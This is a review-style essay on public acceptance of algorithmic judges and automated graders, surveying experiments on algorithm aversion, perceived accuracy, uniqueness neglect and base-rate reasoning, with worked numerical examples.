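The dating study gives a numerical accuracy for both agents, so it allows an estimate of how much more accurate a machine has to be for people to accept it. Because both agents were equally likely to have each feature, the average answer should have been close to 4 if participants had no preference between human and machine as such. It was 3.5, which puts d at −0.5.

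Dividing by a gives about 8 percentage points, so on average participants would have been indifferent between a human expert who was 80% accurate and an algorithm that was 88% accurate. Sampling error alone means the gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 points.

The estimate is larger among participants for whom both agents offered the same degree of control, which is closer to a comparison with all else equal. Their average answer was 3.1, or 0.9 below the midpoint, and the machine would have needed a lead of about 14 points. When only one agent offered the final say, most of the preference for the human disappeared. This suggests that being human is partly a tie-breaker, which matters when the agents don't differ in some more important way. A d that is the same in every situation doesn't capture this effect.

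Neither figure applies easily to courts or classrooms. The researchers did not ask whether participants believed the stated accuracies, so some of the 8 or 14 points may reflect doubt that an algorithm can be right about romance 95% of the time. It is also unclear what participants counted as a correct match. Participants also disagreed widely. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 2.2 on a seven-point scale, so many people wanted the algorithm even with no accuracy advantage, while many others would have refused it even with a large one.

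For investments, the average answers were 3.75 in the hypothetical study and 4.09 with real money, neither reliably different from 4. Schaap and Bosse take this as evidence against a default aversion to algorithms. In the hypothetical study, participants still leaned slightly towards the expert when both agents offered the same return, with averages of 3.38 and 3.64. Overall, any penalty for being a machine was small compared with the effect of an expected profit.

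### Why did people resist an accurate lie detector?

In these studies, participants chose a judge before it had decided anything. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) instead showed people a machine's verdict and measured how far they departed from it.

The 373 participants each read ten short accounts of an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work, and decided whether the writer was lying, for example to get more money from an insurer. A score from a fictitious AI lie detector appeared beside each account, on a slider from certain lie to certain truth. Participants entered their own score on an identical slider. The AI was 54% accurate for one group, barely better than a coin toss, and 89% accurate for the other.

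Loconte and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the final scores separated truths from lies. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The departures in the table are in points on a 100-point scale.

| | AI 54% accurate | AI 89% accurate |
|---|---|---|
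| Average shift towards "truthful" when the AI said "lie" | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Average shift towards "lie" when the AI said "truthful" | 7.8 | 2.7 |
| AUC of the AI alone | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| AUC of participants who saw its scores | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Participants stayed only slightly closer to the AI's scores when it was more accurate. Raising its accuracy by 35 percentage points reduced their average shift away from its scores by about five points for either verdict. The kind of verdict affected the shift far more than accuracy did. Even participants with the accurate AI moved its accusations 17 points towards innocence, and they would have done considerably better by copying its scores.

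One reason is that they did not think the AI was better than they were. After the task, participants compared it with the average human and with themselves, on scales from 1 (the algorithm performed better) to 10 (the human did). Those with the 89% accurate AI gave average answers of 6.06 and 5.95, slightly favouring the human, even though everyone in the final sample had correctly recalled the AI's accuracy in a quiz. Yet earlier research that Loconte and colleagues review finds that laypeople detect lies no better than chance. Participants who believed they outperformed the AI also departed further from its scores, with a rank correlation of 0.34. In the equation, at least some of the resistance works through g, because people overrated the human alternative.

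Overconfidence alone would make people resist both verdicts equally. The researchers explain the greater resistance to accusations with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty until they have a reason for suspicion. A number on a slider gives no such reason, even when it indicates high confidence. Wrongly calling someone a liar also has bad social consequences. Both explanations would apply just as well to accusations by a human expert. No participant saw scores from a human, so the experiment can't show that anyone resisted the AI because it was a machine.

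Loconte and colleagues also stress that people departed more from the AI's verdicts when it was more confident. This is partly arithmetic, because an undecided person who answers near the middle of the slider is automatically further from an extreme score than from a hesitant one. Someone who gives the AI little weight and believes most accounts are true would also end up furthest from its most confident accusations. The experiment didn't reward correct answers, so participants had little reason to reconsider their first impression.

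### What does accuracy mean when no answer is correct?

Whether a statement is a lie or a borrower defaults can be checked against the facts, but many other verdicts, including how to divide money fairly, have no reference answer. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied whom people choose to make such decisions when their own earnings are at stake.

Participants earned tokens through luck in a coin toss, effort in counting zeros, and talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The experimenters then paired them and showed each participant what both had earned from each task. Participants could choose either a human with no stake in the outcome or an algorithm to decide how to redistribute the pair's total. If the two disagreed, a random draw determined whose choice counted. The tokens were worth real money, but nobody knew the exchange rate for each task in advance.

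More than 64% of participants chose the algorithm. The researchers had expected this only where a human might be biased, so in some conditions they told the decision-maker which painting each participant had picked, which could lead it to favour one of them. This made no difference to the result. Participants' attitudes to risk did not explain their choices either, which counts against the idea that they picked the algorithm to avoid one person's whims. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose it.

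After the decision, however, participants were slightly more satisfied if a human had made it, regardless of the actual division. The experiment therefore suggests a positive d if acceptance means choosing a judge, but a small negative d if it means approving of the result.

Accuracy could mean at least three things here. A decision might match the participant's own idea of fairness, match what most people would decide, or follow a recognisable principle, such as equal shares for all or rewards for effort. Chugunova and Luhan built their algorithm on the second idea. It learned from people's decisions in an earlier study, and was more likely to redistribute in situations where those people had been more likely to. Participants judged it largely by the first and third. Their ratings depended on their own earnings and fairness ideals, but they tolerated a decision that departed from those ideals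 if another principle could explain it. They most disliked divisions that followed no principle. An algorithm that reproduces the average of many people's judgments can produce such a division, because the people it learned from may each have followed a different principle.

People who receive a court ruling or an exam mark rarely get to choose who decides, so ratings given after the verdict are probably a more relevant measure than choices made before it. The human was rated slightly higher, even among people who had mostly asked for the machine.

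## How well do people estimate an automated grader's accuracy?

Researchers usually tell participants in an experiment how accurate the machine is. Students graded by software have to estimate its accuracy from their own marks, the model answers and their classmates' complaints. Staff can mark the same answers by hand, so researchers can compare the students' estimates with the grader's real error rates. Hsu and colleagues did this in the programming course with the code-reading questions. The students thought the software rejected almost half of correct answers, but it rejected a tenth.

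### Four estimates from 70 students

Of the 70 students, 49 answered a survey and 21 gave interviews. Each estimated four probabilities on a scale from 0% to 100%.

| | Students' average estimate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks a correct answer wrong | 48% | 10% |
| The software marks a wrong answer correct | 17% | 15% |
| An answer the software marks correct really is correct | 85% | 76% |
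| An answer the software marks wrong really is wrong | 55% | 94% |

Students' average estimate of the false positive rate was nearly right, but fifteen students put the rate at zero, and 86% of the interviewees had never considered that the software might accept a wrong answer. About 90% of students believed that false negatives were more common than false positives, although the instructor had tuned the grader to favor false positives.

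The last row matters most to a student who has just lost a mark. On these estimates, she thinks there is a 45% chance that the software is wrong, but the actual chance is 6%. The actual chance is lower than the 10% false-negative rate because so many of the answers were wrong. The four actual rates are consistent with about 35% of answers being correct, while the students' average estimates are most consistent with about 60%. Students may therefore have overestimated the quality of the answers as well as the harshness of the software, though averages of 70 guesses allow only a rough inference.

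### From error rates to expected marks

Suppose a class submits 200 answers, of which 140 are correct. At its real error rates, the software would reject 14 of the correct answers (10%) and accept 9 of the 60 wrong ones (15%). It would make 23 errors in total, for an accuracy of 88.5%.

A student who believes the false-negative rate is 25%, but is right about false positives, expects 35 + 9 = 44 errors and an accuracy of 78%. A student who held the average estimates in the table would expect about 77 errors and an accuracy of 61%.

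Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but rejecting a correct answer lowers marks and accepting a wrong one raises them. The software gives credit for 126 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so the class gets 135 marks instead of the 140 it deserves. The student who believes the software rejects 25% of correct answers expects 114. If she also overlooks false positives, she expects only 105 marks, but fewer errors (35) and a higher accuracy (82.5%). Overlooking them brings her estimate of accuracy closer to the truth and moves her estimate of marks further from it.

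### Are these beliefs linked to dissatisfaction?

In the regressions, each ten-percentage-point increase in a student's estimate of the false-negative rate went with about 30% lower odds of calling the grading fair and 34% lower odds of being satisfied with it on exams. On homework, where students could resubmit without penalty, the link with satisfaction was weaker and could easily be due to chance. Exams allowed one attempt and no partial credit, so a false negative seemed more harmful there. In fact, staff re-marked every exam answer the software rejected, but never announced this.

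The result for fairness partly reflects the wording of the survey, which asked whether scores on the code-reading questions accurately reflect a student's knowledge. Students who expect many wrong marks are unlikely to agree. The result for exam satisfaction is better evidence but imprecise, since the reduction per ten points could be from about 11% to 53%. Hsu and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and used a lenient statistical threshold that allows one false discovery in five. Dissatisfaction could also lead to higher estimates of the error rate, if students who resent a lost mark blame the software.

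### Why did students expect so many false negatives?

Students notice false negatives much more easily than false positives. A student has reason to suspect an error when the software rejects an answer she believes is right, but not when it accepts a wrong answer she believes is right. Only one interviewee reported having benefited from a false positive.

Students who suspect that the grader wrongly rejected their answer are often mistaken. About a third of the interviewees based their high estimates on several false negatives they thought they had received, which would be unlikely at a false-negative rate of 10%. Hsu and colleagues suggest that students could not reliably tell a false negative from a deserved rejection, and note that the pattern of appeals on the exam that Azad and colleagues studied suggested the same.

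Another third relied on what they had heard from classmates. The course forum contained many complaints about the grader, and students whose answers it had marked correctly had little reason to post.

More than three quarters of the students thought the software looked for keywords, and some reasoned that its designers must have left out acceptable words. Almost none knew that it had learned from hundreds of past students' answers. A wrong theory can lead students to write answers that the software rejects. One student wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible, although some words counted against an answer and longer answers tended to score lower.

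People may expect machines to be strict even without experience of them. In *The computer judge*, English, Denison and Friedman (2021) asked 551 Americans in two experiments about a bus company on trial for the death of a woman's dog. In the second, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely a judge was to find against the company. The average rating was 5.30 for a computer judge, 4.61 for a human judge, and 4.36 among participants who imagined themselves as the judge. The researchers suggest that people expect a machine to decide on less evidence, perhaps in either direction. Hsu's students expected only strictness, whereas a machine that decided too readily in both directions would also accept many wrong answers.

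### How does seeing errors change belief?

In their forecasting studies, Dietvorst and colleagues controlled which errors people saw, which nobody had done in the classroom. In the study of business-school applicants, they randomly assigned 361 people to watch 15 forecasts by the model, make 15 forecasts themselves, do both, or do neither. After each forecast, participants saw how well the applicant had done. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

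People who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform them.

Some loss of confidence is reasonable, because people in the airline task had expected far more of the model than it delivered. But human forecasts were even worse, and participants who saw both could compare them. In one study, 354 participants chose between the model and an anonymous earlier participant. Seeing the model perform also made them less likely to choose it, so loyalty to one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

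Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose more confidence in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. In their example, a driver who picks a slow route himself soon forgets it, but one whose GPS picks it hesitates to use the device again. This effect works through g in the equation, because the machine's perceived accuracy falls further than its record justifies.

Students probably get a more distorted picture than these participants did. The participants saw all 15 outcomes, while students mostly notice the rejections they disagree with.

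### Does it help to disclose the accuracy?

If students reject a grader because they underestimate it, telling them its accuracy should help. Orgill, Rice and colleagues tested this in an introductory computing course at a US university (*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, 2026). They randomly assigned 81 students to receive information about the grader and 74 to a control group that learned only that an AI would grade their work. Both groups answered code-reading questions, got written feedback from a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model, and filled in a survey.

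The informed group first read that the grader was about as accurate as human graders, that its developers had used real student answers, and that it judged overall meaning rather than keywords. They then took a short quiz to check their understanding. After the quiz, each question showed the grader's past accuracy on that question and the number of student answers that figure was based on. The researchers aimed for an accuracy above 80% and at least 20 answers per question.

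The table gives average agreement on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Informed group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I received accurate grading | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback helps me improve | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I like this grader | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| I am satisfied with my experience | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| I would like it for exam preparation | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
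| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Perceived accuracy rose by 0.31 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Liking, satisfaction and willingness to have the software grade exams did not measurably change. Among those who commented, similar shares of the informed group (26%) and the control group (30%) complained that the software was too strict.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of perceived accuracy on acceptance. The difference in willingness to accept exam grading was −0.06 points, but with sampling error alone, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.3. If a one-point rise in perceived accuracy raised acceptance by half a point, the disclosure would have raised acceptance by only 0.15 points, which is well within that range.

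The rise in perceived accuracy is also uncertain, because it is the only clear difference among nine survey questions, although the information addressed this belief most directly. Orgill and colleagues asked students how much they agreed with a statement, not for a percentage, so it is unclear whether the informed students' beliefs became more correct or just more favourable. We also can't tell what changed their minds, because they received the accuracy figures together with the explanation, the quiz and the advice to reword a rejected answer.

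Both groups already liked the grader. Without any information about its accuracy, students in the control group averaged 0.84 on exam grading, a little under halfway from "neutral" to "agree". Orgill and colleagues suggest several reasons why these students were more positive than those in earlier studies. They may have grown used to AI in class, and they knew they could appeal marks in their course. The task was also to grade short descriptions of code, where software may seem more trustworthy than on mathematical proofs.

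### When the software is the usual choice

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, asked whether people judge a machine's errors harshly partly because the machine is usually the newcomer, replacing a human who already does the job. Their two experiments had 1,199 participants in total.

In the first experiment, participants read about a college that screens applicants. Some read that a human admissions officer had done this for ten years, that about 85% of colleges used human officers, and that colleges depended on them. The rest read the same about an algorithm. A state commission then tested the officer or algorithm on 100 former students, and it missed 16 of the 30 who had failed to graduate. The second experiment had the same structure, but the human or algorithm inspected 100 loudspeakers and missed 12 of the 30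 faulty ones.

Participants rated how serious and worrying the error was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score from 1 to 6. Participants also recommended using either humans or algorithms for the next five years.

| | Admissions, human usual | Admissions, algorithm usual | Speakers, human usual | Speakers, algorithm usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the human's error | 4.23 | 4.60 | 4.68 | 4.93 |
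| Severity of the algorithm's error | 5.01 | 4.91 | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| Recommend humans after a human's error | 55.5% | 18.0% | 48.3% | 7.2% |
| Recommend algorithms after an algorithm's error | 10.8% | 19.3% | 6.0% | 30.7% |

When the human was the usual choice, participants judged the algorithm's error more severely than the human's, by 0.78 points for admissions and 0.68 for speakers. When the algorithm was the usual choice, the gaps shrank to 0.31 and 0.23. In the admissions story, most of the change came from harsher ratings of the human, while the algorithm's rating improved by only 0.10 points.

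The recommendations changed far more. An erring human lost the advantage in the admissions story and fell well behind an erring algorithm in the speaker story. Tariq and colleagues call this "alternate aversion", an aversion to whichever option is not the established one.

But a method that 85% of colleges have adopted presumably works, and replacing it costs money. Participants who recommended it may have inferred that it was more accurate than the untested alternative. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their data can't rule it out. If participants did make this inference, much of the effect on recommendations works through perceived accuracy. The severity ratings are harder to explain this way, because participants still saw the algorithm's error as worse even when the algorithm was the established choice. People may expect fewer errors from a machine and so be more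 disappointed by the same number.

The experiments may help explain why Orgill's students were so positive, since their course had used automated grading all semester. But the experiment used a different grader, and students liked the course's usual software much less.

### How do the mark and the alternative matter?

Students' opinions of an automated grader also depend on the grade it gives them and on their opinion of the person it would replace. *Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems* (Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared how fair 228 South Korean college students found AI graders and professors. The students generally favoured professors. Those discontented with the current grading system were more open to AI, especially if they received a low grade, but students who received a high grade preferred a professor however discontented they were.

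Jones-Jang and colleagues attribute discontented students' greater openness to AI to self-interest. A belief about accuracy could produce much the same pattern. Discontented students may think that professors often misjudge their work, and a low grade seems to confirm it. They would then be more open to AI because they expect less of professors rather than more of AI. The experiment varied students' grades but not their discontent, which they already had, so it can't establish that discontent itself made them more open.

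In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) had ChatGPT grade 27 students' final programming projects with the same rubric that teaching assistants had already used. The AI gave higher grades, but 60% of the students thought the teaching assistants' grading was fairer. They still rated the AI's fairness at 4.2 out of 5 when asked about it alone, and 57% found its feedback clearer.

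Several students gave accuracy as their reason. One group said the AI had marked features in their project as missing and given them 29 out of 68 points. Others valued the assistants' knowledge of their effort and progress, which a rubric may not count. The 60% is only about 16 of 27 students, and the assistants' grades had the advantage of being official.

In both of these studies, students knew who had graded the work before they formed an opinion. Thomas, Yildirim-Erbasli and Hariharan (2026), in *Exploring Undergraduate Students' Perceptions of AI vs. Human Scoring and Feedback*, withheld that information at first. They showed 159 Canadian undergraduates sample pieces of writing with scores and comments from either a human or ChatGPT-4, and asked their opinions of AI grading before and after revealing the source. Students often couldn't tell whether the grader was human or AI. Exposure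 to AI grading lowered their confidence in AI scoring, and human grading generally left a better impression.

Students who had mistaken the AI's marks for a human's ended up with more favourable views, while those who had mistaken a human's marks for an AI's ended up with less favourable ones. Some of the first group may have been impressed that the software could pass for a person, and some of the second may have guessed "AI" because they already thought the marks were poor. The scores and comments stayed the same when students learned their source, so a change of opinion at that point can't have come from new evidence about the quality of the grading. Students may still have changed their beliefs about that quality, since someone who learns that a machine gave a mark may start to doubt that the mark is right.

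### Which objections survive a correct estimate?

Some of the resistance in Hsu's course comes from a factual error, and a student who learned that the false-negative rate was 10%, not 48%, might drop her objection. Preferring human graders may also be a mistake, depending on how accurate those graders are. About 41% of interviewees wanted manual grading because they thought computers interpret language badly, but Hsu and colleagues say the software made about as many mistakes as teaching assistants with average experience, and fewer than inexperienced ones.

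Schneider, Richner and Riser (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers*, disagree. They cite human error rates of 0.5% to 6% for repetitive tasks and conclude that a grader with 90% accuracy is clearly worse than a person. The figures for teaching assistants are probably a better comparison for this course, because they come from the same kind of question that the software graded, while the 0.5% to 6% range covers repetitive work in general. Schneider and colleagues may well be right about exams that staff check twice.

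Students who correctly estimate the software's accuracy can still object to its use. If a student gives five correct answers on an exam and each independently has a 10% chance of being rejected, she has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of losing at least one mark. She can reasonably find that unacceptable, and would presumably say the same of a teaching assistant with the same error rate. Correcting a mistaken estimate would not remove this objection, but the objection does not make d negative, because it is to the error rate and not to the machine.

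Correct information can create new objections. When the interviewers told students about false positives, 59% worried that classmates would get marks they didn't deserve. They saw no remedy, since few students would appeal against such marks. An instructor who disclosed both error rates could therefore relieve one complaint and provoke another. Orgill's students saw only an overall accuracy figure for each question, which does not separate false positives from false negatives.

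To find d in a classroom, researchers would have to compare software with human graders whom students believe to be equally accurate. Orgill and colleagues came closest by asking students whether they would rather wait a week for a human's feedback or have the automated grader's at once. The averages were −0.02 in the informed group and −0.05 in the control group, so students were evenly divided whether or not they knew the accuracy figures. Since waiting is a drawback, this means that students on average preferred human feedback by enough to offset about a week's delay, either because they expected it to be better or because it came from a person.

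## Are automated judges accepted less on unusual cases?

An overall accuracy figure averages over routine and unusual cases. A defendant may believe that an algorithm is right 93% of the time and still expect it to get her own case wrong because her circumstances are unusual. Several experiments suggest that people expect machines to overlook such circumstances. There is weaker evidence that they therefore reject automated judges on unusual cases. In the most direct test with legal disputes, calling the disputes rare instead of common made almost no difference overall.

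### Four kinds of hard case

People call a case "hard" for at least four reasons. It may be rare, like a dispute over the salvage of a shipwreck. It may be unlike the machine's training data. Rare cases often are, but developers can deliberately collect many examples of a rare offence. Everyday cases may also differ from the training data, for example when a city adopts a bail algorithm built on another city's records. A case may also be ambiguous, so that informed people disagree about the right verdict. Or it may be emotionally charged, like a custody battle, even if it is common and legally straightforward.

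An atypical case differs from most of the cases the judge usually handles or was built on. It may be rare or involve unfamiliar data, but ambiguity or emotion alone doesn't make a case atypical.

Each kind of difficulty affects accuracy differently. A machine is likely to do worse on cases unlike its training data. A human judge can also get a rare case wrong if she has never seen one like it. When a case is ambiguous, the reference label is doubtful whether a person or a machine decides. Emotion need not affect accuracy, although people may think that a judge has to understand the feelings in a case to decide it correctly.

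### When a human should get the atypical cases

In this invented example, a court has 1,000 cases, 100 of them atypical. The machine decides 96% of typical cases correctly but only 70% of atypical ones. A human judge decides 90% of both kinds correctly. The table shows how many correct verdicts each arrangement produces.

| | 900 typical cases | 100 atypical cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 864 | 70 | 934 (93.4%) |
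| Human decides everything | 810 | 90 | 900 (90.0%) |
| Human decides all atypical cases, machine the rest | 864 | 90 | 954 (95.4%) |
| Human decides half of the atypical cases, machine the rest | 864 | 80 | 944 (94.4%) |

The machine is better overall, but the best arrangement is for the human to handle the atypical cases. Somebody has to recognise those cases first, and missing half of them halves the benefit.

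Transferring an atypical case to the human raises the chance of a correct verdict by 20 percentage points, but transferring a typical one by mistake lowers it by 6. Transfers therefore increase the number of correct verdicts only if more than about 23% of the transferred cases are atypical. If the court spots 50 atypical cases but also transfers 200 typical ones, it gets 932 verdicts right, slightly fewer than if it had left every case to the machine.

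A person who knows these figures and cares only about accuracy will accept the machine on typical cases and reject it on atypical ones. Her d is zero for both. On the invented scale used earlier, where a judge believed to be 80% accurate gets a 4 and one believed to be 90% accurate gets a 5, she gives the human a 5 on every case and gives the machine a 5.6 on typical cases and a 3 on atypical ones. A researcher who knew only that she believes the machine is 93.4% accurate overall would expect her to give it a 5.34 on atypical cases, and might attribute the 2.34-point difference to prejudice against machines.

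### Does calling a dispute rare reduce acceptance?

In *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) measured acceptance by asking Japanese adults whether an AI or a human should decide 46 legal disputes, each described in a single sentence.

The 1,384 participants in the first study answered on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely human). They leaned towards the human on 44 of the 46 disputes. The average was highest for a divorce (3.06) and lowest for a crash between motorists who ran a red light (2.46). A factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, produced two clusters. One was mostly about rules and institutions, such as a patent infringement or a company's data leak, and averaged 2.65. The other was mostly about personal conflict and violence and averaged 2.89.

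Participants wanted a human judge most for the divorce, an emotional case, and were almost indifferent about the patent dispute (2.52). Divorces are far more common than patent disputes, so if rarity put people off an AI judge, the order should have been the reverse.

The second study tested rarity directly. Participants read one of four randomly assigned introductions, then rated the same 46 disputes. Each introduction called the disputes either common matters with established precedents or "rare legal matters requiring case-specific judgment". It also stressed either personal suffering or calm disagreement about facts. Fujita and Watamura predicted that people would accept AI less for disputes they had been told were rare.

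They report no overall effect of rarity. Calling the disputes rare seems to have moved the average answer towards the human by less than a tenth of a point, on a scale that now ran from 1 (definitely AI) to 5 (definitely human). This is a rough estimate from their published averages, and it assumes that women made up a similar share of each group.

They do report an interaction among rarity, emotion and gender. When the introduction called the disputes common, stressing the suffering moved women's average answer from about 2.4 to 2.8, towards the human, and men's from about 2.6 to 2.4, towards the AI. When it called them rare, stressing the suffering had no clear effect on either group. The interaction is tiny (η² = 0.007, or less than 1% of the variance) and barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.044).

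The interaction may not be real. The researchers excluded 67% of their 1,818 recruits, many for wrongly answering whether the introduction had described common disputes or emotional ones. When they excluded only people who failed ordinary attention checks, which left 1,075, the interaction was no longer significant. Fujita and Watamura attribute the difference to careless respondents. But excluding people for how they understood the introduction also weakens the random assignment, because some introductions were evidently harder to understand than others. The final groups ranged from 124 to 206 people. If the groups started out equal in size, 45% of one remained and only 27% of another, and the people who remained may differ between groups in more than attentiveness.

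Fujita and Watamura also conclude, without support from their data, that men and women alike preferred a human for rare disputes. They take 2.5 as the midpoint of the second study's 1-to-5 scale, but the midpoint is 3, and 43 of the 46 disputes averaged below it, which means participants preferred AI for them. The exceptions were divorce, child custody and helping someone to commit suicide. It isn't clear why these participants were so much more favourable to AI than those in the first study, since both the scale and the selection of participants had changed.

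The weak effect of rarity may reflect how the study manipulated rarity more than people's attitudes. Participants who read in the introduction that disputes over undelivered internet purchases are rare probably still pictured an ordinary dispute, because the problem is familiar.

Participants' expectations of AI, measured by a questionnaire, were the best predictor of acceptance. They accounted for about a quarter of the variance that the other predictors left unexplained (η² = 0.252). The η² was 0.041 for perceived risks of AI and 0.029 for gender. People who expect a lot from AI presumably also expect it to decide correctly, so the result is compatible with acceptance following perceived accuracy. The support is weak, because someone who simply likes AI would score high on both the questionnaire and acceptance. Fujita and Watamura did not ask participants how often they thought an AI or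 a human would decide each kind of dispute correctly.

### Uniqueness neglect

People may feel that their own case is special even if they don't care whether that type of dispute is rare. Research on this began in medicine, where a diagnosis is also a judgment about a case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) ran experiments on whether people accept screening, diagnosis and treatment from an AI. They proposed that people resist medical AI because of "uniqueness neglect", a concern that a machine is less able than a human to account for a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances.

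Several of their results fit this, and a general dislike of machines would not explain them. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when participants were considering care for somebody else. But participants were reluctant to recommend a computer for other people whose medical condition the researchers had described as unique.

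Researchers disagreed about how strong the resistance is. In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with either another human or a computer, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant indifference. When the computer's record was only as good as the human's, they preferred the human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that the preference reversed when the computer's record was better. Average answers were between 4.64 and 5.25 when the computer's record was slightly better and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much better.

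Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise, only that people favour a better provider less strongly if it is a machine. In the terms used here, both sides agree that d is negative and that a sufficient lead in accuracy outweighs it. Longoni and colleagues also cite a conjoint experiment in which the type of provider influenced choices slightly more than accuracy did. The accuracies in that experiment ranged only from 81% to 87%, so a wider range could have made accuracy the larger influence. The value participants attached to an automated provider averaged −29.8 with a standard deviation of 52.2, so a sizeable minority probably preferred the machine.

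A negative d is only one possible reading. In a second comment, *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) observe that uniqueness neglect implies distrust of the stated accuracy. A patient can accept that a machine has been right about 90% of past patients and still doubt that the figure applies to her. If she thinks the machine has a 75% chance of being right about her and a doctor has a 90% chance, her preference for the doctor comes entirely through g. Telling participants that the doctor and the machine have the same record therefore does not make them believe that both are equally likely to be right about their own case.

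Patients cannot all be right to think this way. If a machine is right about 90% of patients, their individual chances of a correct result average 90%, so patients who on average expect less are on average mistaken. In the invented court, if all 1,000 people thought their own case was among the 100 atypical ones and insisted on a human judge, the court would decide 900 cases correctly instead of 934.

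Uniqueness neglect also may not be about accuracy. A patient may want to be treated as an individual even if that doesn't improve the diagnosis, and this wish belongs in d. Describing the AI as personalised would satisfy the wish and also raise the accuracy she expects in her own case, so the experiment on personalised care can't separate the two effects.

*Uniqueness neglect on consumer resistance to AI* (Mou, Xu and Hu, 2023), a follow-up, gives some support to the idea that more than accuracy is involved. In its four studies, uniqueness neglect increased resistance to AI by reducing users' trust in the interaction. The effect was weaker when the AI used gaze more or was physically farther from the user. Neither feature has much to do with whether a diagnosis is correct, although a patient might take a machine's gaze as a sign that it is attending to her. The studies extend the original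 finding to new conditions rather than directly replicating it.

People also mention uniqueness without prompting. One experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 302 people about using AI either to make moral decisions or to check whether others comply with moral rules. Preference for the AI averaged 34.5 for making decisions and 46.9 for checking compliance, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. When participants explained their answers about moral decisions, they mainly said that each situation is unique and needs a human touch. For compliance checks, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% for decisions. People may therefore think an AI overlooks special circumstances when it makes moral decisions but value its impartiality when it checks compliance.

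### How people expect a computer to treat individual evidence

A judge who ignores what is special about a case would presumably rely on what is true of most cases. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) tested whether people expect computers to do this. Its six experiments had 2,664 participants in total, and the first four used a story about a bus company and a dead dog.

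In some versions of the bus story, the only evidence is that the Blue company runs 85% of the buses in the area. This is a base rate, a fact about buses in general. In other versions, the only evidence is about the particular bus that killed the dog. A witness who identifies buses correctly 85% of the time says it was blue.

The two sorts of evidence are equally reliable on average but fail on different cases. Suppose that each company causes accidents in proportion to its fleet. A judge who always blames Blue is right in 85% of cases, but wrong in every case where Green caused the accident. A judge who follows the witness is also right in 85% of cases, whichever company was at fault. An innocent Blue company would therefore be certain to lose before the first judge but have an 85% chance of winning before the second.

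In the first four experiments, participants thought that both the human judge and the computer would be more likely to convict on testimony than on the other kind of evidence, and that the computer would be more likely than the human to convict on either kind. English and colleagues had expected people to think that the human would give more weight to the witness and that the computer would treat both kinds of evidence alike.

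The fifth experiment, with 707 people, used a story about a taxi that had either injured a woman or rushed her to hospital. This time the prediction held. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the human judge 0.53 points more likely to act on testimony than on a base rate. For the computer, the difference was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

Only the earlier experiments had shown cartoon-like pictures of the judges, so the sixth varied the pictures among 935 people. Those who read only text expected the computer to ignore the distinction, with a difference of 0.05 points, compared with 0.72 for the human. Those who saw the cartoons expected the computer to be sensitive to it, with a difference of 0.47, so the belief that computers ignore the distinction is not very firm. The researchers suspect that a cartoon computer seems more like a person because it resembles a character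 in a story.

Giving individual evidence priority can be a mistake, so expecting a computer to treat the two kinds of evidence alike doesn't necessarily mean expecting it to be wrong. In a classic problem that English and colleagues describe, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a green cab caused an accident. The witness would correctly report a green cab in 12% of accidents (0.15 × 0.80) and mistake a blue cab for a green one in 17% (0.85 × 0.20), so the chance that the cab was green is 12/29, or 41%. People often neglect the base rate and side with the witness, but a judge who combined both kinds of evidence would conclude that the cab was probably blue.

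Participants in these experiments predicted verdicts but didn't say which judge they thought would be correct or which they would accept. The results make it plausible that people expect computers to do worse on atypical cases, but the experiments did not measure this.

### Cases where nobody is sure of the answer

Ambiguous cases are different because people have no view of the correct verdict, so perceived accuracy has little meaning. *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements* uses an example from research on cooperation, in which an employee refuses to help a colleague known for behaving selfishly. Researchers call this "justified defection" because withholding help from free riders can sustain cooperation, but many people decline to call it either good or bad.

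In the first of two experiments, participants saw a human or AI manager judge the refusal as good or bad. Their acceptance of the judgment did not differ significantly between human and AI managers. In the second, participants compared two evaluators who disagreed. They preferred the AI's judgment to the human's when the AI called the refusal good and the human called it bad. They had no clear preference when these verdicts were swapped, or when the evaluators were both humans or both AIs.

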